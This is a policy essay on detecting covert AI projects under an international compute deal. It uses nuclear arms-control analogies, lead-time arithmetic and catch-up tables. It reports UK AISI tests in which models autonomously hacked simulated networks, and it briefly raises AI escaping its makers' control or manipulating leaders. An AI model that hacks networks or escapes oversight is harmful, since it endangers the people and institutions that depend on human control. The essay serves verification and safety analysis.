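In a similar table for AI, each row would be a size of hidden chip stock. The earlier calculations give some idea of what stocks of 10,000 and 500,000 H100e could do. The chance of hiding each stock is much harder to estimate, because inspectors have never searched for one under a deal. A training run also has no signal as distinctive as the ground waves from an explosion, which spread whether or not anyone has permission to inspect the site.

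The gains would also be harder to read from such a table. A hundred 1-ton explosions can't show a designer what one 100-ton explosion would, but computation accumulates over time, so a small hidden stock of chips may be harmless for a year and dangerous after ten, if the chips last. Some AI methods work well only at large scale, which would partly limit what a small stock could achieve, much as small nuclear tests limit what designers can learn.

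Better methods would also change the entries, because the same hidden chips could do more every year. By contrast, the largest nuclear test a country could hide has shrunk as monitoring has improved. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) put the limit at one or two kilotons. Ten years later, it was less than one kiloton across most of the Northern Hemisphere.

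The National Research Council left espionage and the transfer of designs out of its analysis. For AI, that would be a serious omission, because a project with stolen weights or published methods could gain far more from the same chips than one without them.

The largest difference is that a hidden AI model might help design a better one, whereas a country secretly developing nuclear weapons has to risk a larger explosion to learn how a larger weapon works. An AI table would therefore need separate entries for different starting models and for how many years a stock of chips stays hidden. The proposed experiments with isolated research teams would supply some of these. Governments could estimate the chances of detection by having one team hide chips and another try to find them.

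## How large a lead would have to be to matter

Arms controllers usually judge cheating by what the cheat gains and how soon the other side finds out. Paul Nitze, one of President Reagan's arms negotiators, set out this test in 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a ban on American and Soviet medium-range ground-launched missiles. He thought verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit.

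The INF Treaty shows how the test works. Arms Control Wonk's *Responding to the INF Treaty Violation* (2017) quotes testimony from the same year by Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser. He doubted that even a hundred secretly deployed SS-20s, Soviet missiles banned by the treaty, would have much military effect, but he expected far-reaching political effects.

Russia later broke the treaty with a new cruise missile. According to HuffPost's *The INF Treaty and Russia's Challenge to U.S. Security*, the United States reacted mildly, partly because it had detected the violation well before Russia could exploit it and partly because the missile barely changed the military balance in Europe. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) proposed improving the detection and tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, to deny Russia the benefit of its missile without building a similar one.

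The United States took much longer to decide how to respond to the missile than to detect it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes an American review of possible responses that was still going on in 2017, three years after Carnegie's proposal. The delay did the United States little harm because the missile gained Russia so little.

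### Comparing the times

For AI, the test compares two sums of time, both counted from the start of the violation. The cheat needs time to build a capability (*B*) and to put it to use (*U*). The other side needs time to detect the violation (*D*), decide what to do (*C*) and carry out a response (*R*). The response comes in time if

*D* + *C* + *R* < *B* + *U*

The covert project with 500,000 H100e would need about 18 years to reach superintelligence. If inspectors found it after ten years, governments argued for two more, and the response took one, governments would still have five years to spare. A project with 1.5 million H100e would finish in seven or eight years, before the inspectors found it.

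Daley points out that a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it can produce evidence before the model is finished. But a developer can make an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without a new training run for inspectors to notice. Daley wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences that escalate in stages.

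Agreeing on the consequences beforehand would shorten *C*. Miles Brundage suggests something similar in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned from experts on AI and security. His responses range from cutting off access to new chips, through tariffs and embargoes, to military action in extreme cases, and each would have a clear trigger.

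Putting an AI to use could take anywhere from hours to decades. A model can be used to attack computer networks on the day its training ends, but a fleet of robot submarines would first have to be built in shipyards. Much of the disagreement about how large a lead has to be comes from people imagining different uses.

### Why a few months might be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that whether one project gets such an advantage depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has begun, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

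In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a slower transition could still give one project a decisive advantage. The transition would speed up technology in general, so a lead of a few months could contain as much progress as a lead of many years now. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead at the usual pace. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made related arguments about small leads between nations.

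*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example of what such an acceleration could do. Suppose that from 2030, AI makes submarine-detection technology improve ten times as fast. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has first deployed, the technology would have advanced as much as it otherwise would have in a century. Those submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find.

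The same paper describes how a gradual improvement in AI could produce a sudden military advantage. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. A planner who looks twelve decisions ahead can avoid a trap that becomes visible at the eleventh, but one who looks only ten ahead will miss it. A slightly better AI could therefore set traps that the other side couldn't avoid. Pruet and colleagues present this as a possibility, and they consider it equally uncertain whether capabilities will grow gently or abruptly as developers add resources.

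A covert project would find it hard to turn a lead in ideas into a lead in weapons. To detect submarines, for example, it would have to build sensors, test them at sea and install them across an ocean. Acceleration makes each month of a lead worth more, but it also helps the other side once it starts to catch up, so the lead may not last as long.

### Why nuclear weapons and slow armies might blunt a lead

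James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks even a large lead in AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by either. A rival with better AI, a larger economy and swarms of drones would still risk losing cities if it invaded.

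To escape that risk, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If the rival had 300 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 300 would be only 5 percent.

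An attacker might instead disable the systems that control the weapons. Fearon proposes disconnecting those systems from outside networks much more rigorously. A country facing a near-perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, or send them by sea. Fearon admits having no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and officers.

Many of these countermeasures take time, and a state would adopt them only if it expected the danger. Secrecy therefore makes Fearon's argument less reassuring, because a government that thought AI had stopped improving might see no reason to hide more weapons or rebuild its communications. But nuclear states already prepare for surprises, and a state running a covert project would have to be confident that it had not overlooked any of its rival's defenses.

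Fearon does expect AI to matter in conflicts where national survival isn't at stake. A state that could disable an opponent's military communications while protecting its own might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. It might seize territory that its rival wouldn't risk a nuclear war to defend. A lead could therefore decide a war over Taiwan, for example, without letting the winner impose its will on all rivals.

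Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI offers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories and thousands of small decisions, many of which people disagree about. Secrecy would make this work harder, as it did for the Soviet biological weapons program.

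Limited computing power would also restrict how widely a secret project could use its AI. A project with 500,000 H100e could run millions of AI workers, but lawful users with 100 times as many chips could run 100 times as many workers, each only slightly less able. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much AI output each country can sustain and how quickly its government could redirect chips in an emergency. A country that was slow to redirect its chips might get little benefit from its larger stock during the first weeks of a crisis.

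### What leads of a few months have brought so far

China's best models have been months behind America's, and the United States hasn't gained dominance over China as a result. Pruet and colleagues estimate that America has more than five million processors dedicated to AI, which can generate several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. The researchers don't think output on that scale has yet changed the foundations of national power.

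This is some evidence against the idea that any lead of a few months is decisive. But the leading companies have mostly sold access to their models, and none of those models could do AI research entirely by itself. A government that kept a better model secret and used it against a rival might gain more.

Recent hacking tests show how much difference a model generation can make. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, gives results from the hardest one.

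Zero Energy, as the institute calls this network, has stronger security than the earlier one and no weakness that its designers planted for a model to find. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, it took five months to design, build and secure. These were the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
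|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which might have given real defenders time to notice and stop it. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version, though a state with its own copy of a model could remove them too.

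A jump from no successes to complete success can also exaggerate the underlying improvement. The April simulation had 32 steps. A model with a 90 percent chance of completing each step and no retries would finish all 32 about 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 72 percent of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports large but less abrupt gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in tests on real software and hardware. Success rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

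But an attacker may care more about finishing the attack than about the average improvement per step. A modest lead in general ability could therefore let an attacker reliably enter a network that it would otherwise fail to enter. This would resemble the planning traps that Pruet and colleagues describe.

A tenfold lead in effective compute equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace. Only seven months passed between the report of Mythos Preview's success in April and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become more than four times as long in ten months. A covert project with that lead might therefore be able to break into many networks that had resisted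 every lawful model.

A covert project wouldn't need many chips for hacking. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, an attack that uses $168 of computing takes 84 hours on one chip, and 10,000 H100s could carry out almost 3,000 such attacks a day. A shortage of chips would therefore limit the project's research much more than its hacking.

The lawful side could use its own models to find and repair weaknesses before an attack. Nobody knows how well a slightly older model with far more chips would defend a network against a newer one. AISI could test this by having last year's best model defend Zero Energy against this year's, and varying how many chips each side gets. The results would help negotiators judge how much a lead of a given size matters.

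### Catching up after discovery

Once inspectors find a covert project, the lawful side could try to catch up by using its larger stock of chips. The following example assumes that:

- a deal froze lawful AI at the level of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train;
- the covert project has 40,000 H100e, enough to do a run of that size in a year;
- its methods have become ten times as efficient, so its best model has ten times the effective compute of Grok 4;
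- the lawful side has 100 times as many chips, 4 million H100e, but knows only the old methods;
- governments need one month to decide, and companies need three to reassemble their teams and prepare.

Using the old methods, the lawful side needs a training run ten times as large as Grok 4's to match the project's model. That run takes 36 days on 4 million H100e. Including the four months of preparation, the lawful side could erase the lead in a little over five months.

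More generally, if the covert project trains its model for a year with methods *m* times as efficient, and the lawful side has *k* times as many chips, the lawful side needs *m* ÷ *k* years to match it. If the covert methods were ten times as efficient, the lawful side would need a year with ten times as many chips, or five years if the deal had destroyed so many that it had only twice as many. The overhang that makes a failed deal so dangerous would also speed up this response.

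The covert project would also keep improving during the preparations, and it would have longer to improve if inspectors found it late. This table shows how long after discovery the lawful side would match the best model the project has when lawful training begins. In the last column, inspectors discover the project a year after it gets ten times ahead.

| Covert project's yearly gain in methods | Prompt discovery | Discovery a year late |
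|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (0.1 factors of ten) | 5.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 2-fold | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 6.6 months | 2.5 years |
| 100-fold | 9.6 months | 47 years |

If the covert project improves slowly, discovering it late gives it an extra year to use its lead but barely delays the lawful side's recovery. If its methods improve a hundredfold a year, the lawful side can no longer catch up by adding chips to old methods and would have to steal the new methods or find its own. With those methods and 100 times as many chips as the covert project, the lawful side could repeat a year-long run in about four days.

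The bottom rows are unlikely for a project with so few chips. The AI Futures Project's central estimate is that having a hundredth of the compute slows progress 36-fold. For the project to gain one factor of ten a year, lawful developers with the same AI would have to be capable of gaining about 36 factors of ten a year, compared with about 1.2 recently. Even the top row would require them to be capable of 3.6. These rates are more believable if the project finds research methods that need far less compute, or if the 36-fold estimate is much too high.

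These assumptions about the lawful side may be too optimistic. Governments took years to decide how to respond to Russia's missile, and after the Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium, the United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. After a long halt, experienced researchers would be scarce. The first training run might fail, and companies would need time to test the new model for safety.

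### When catching up is the wrong response

The calculation treats a faster training run as a solution, but that run would break the limits the deal was supposed to enforce. If both sides signed because they feared losing control of superintelligence, racing to match a cheater would bring back that danger. The side that didn't cheat would have a strong reason to destroy or seize the hidden chips instead.

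That could take days if inspectors knew where all the chips were. But copies of the model might survive elsewhere, and the project's staff would still know its methods. Even so, the cheat would have much less capacity to use or improve the model while the lawful side strengthened its defences.

How large a lead governments think would be decisive would influence whether they chose force. In an example from Pruet and colleagues, a state that is permanently behind in AI must decide whether to attack its rival's AI program. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, waiting harms the state less than a war would. If a small further gain could give the rival decisive power, attacking may look better. Karl Mueller writes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. Exaggerating a hidden project's lead could therefore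 cause a war that the actual lead didn't justify.

### Before and after AI can do the research

The effect of a tenfold lead depends on whether AI can do all the work of AI research. Until it can, a better model helps human researchers, hackers and planners, but people still set much of the pace. The covert project might steal secrets or prepare an advantage in a local war, but the lawful side would probably have months or years to respond before its position became hopeless.

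Beyond that level, progress might accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. The project's lead could then grow faster than anyone expected when the deal was signed, and a response that would have been quick enough a year earlier might come too late. The danger is greatest if inspectors assume the project will keep moving at its old pace and so respond slowly.

The level at which a deal stops lawful AI therefore matters a great deal. If a covert project starts level with lawful models and gains 0.1 factors of ten a year, it needs 20 years to automate research when those models are two factors of ten short of doing so, and five years when they are half a factor short. Plan A's ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, would be near or beyond the point where AI can automate research. A covert project slightly above that ceiling, with a tenfold lead, could be much more dangerous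 than one with the same lead over a 2025 model, but the lawful side would also have automated researchers and far more chips to run them on.

MIRI expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, so it considers a covert project's lead over lawful developers less important than how capable the hidden AI becomes. Nitze's test assumes that the violator gets a benefit and that the other side can take it away. If the hidden AI escapes its makers' control, nobody benefits, and lawful developers can't undo the harm by building their own AI. A response would help only if it came before the covert project finished.
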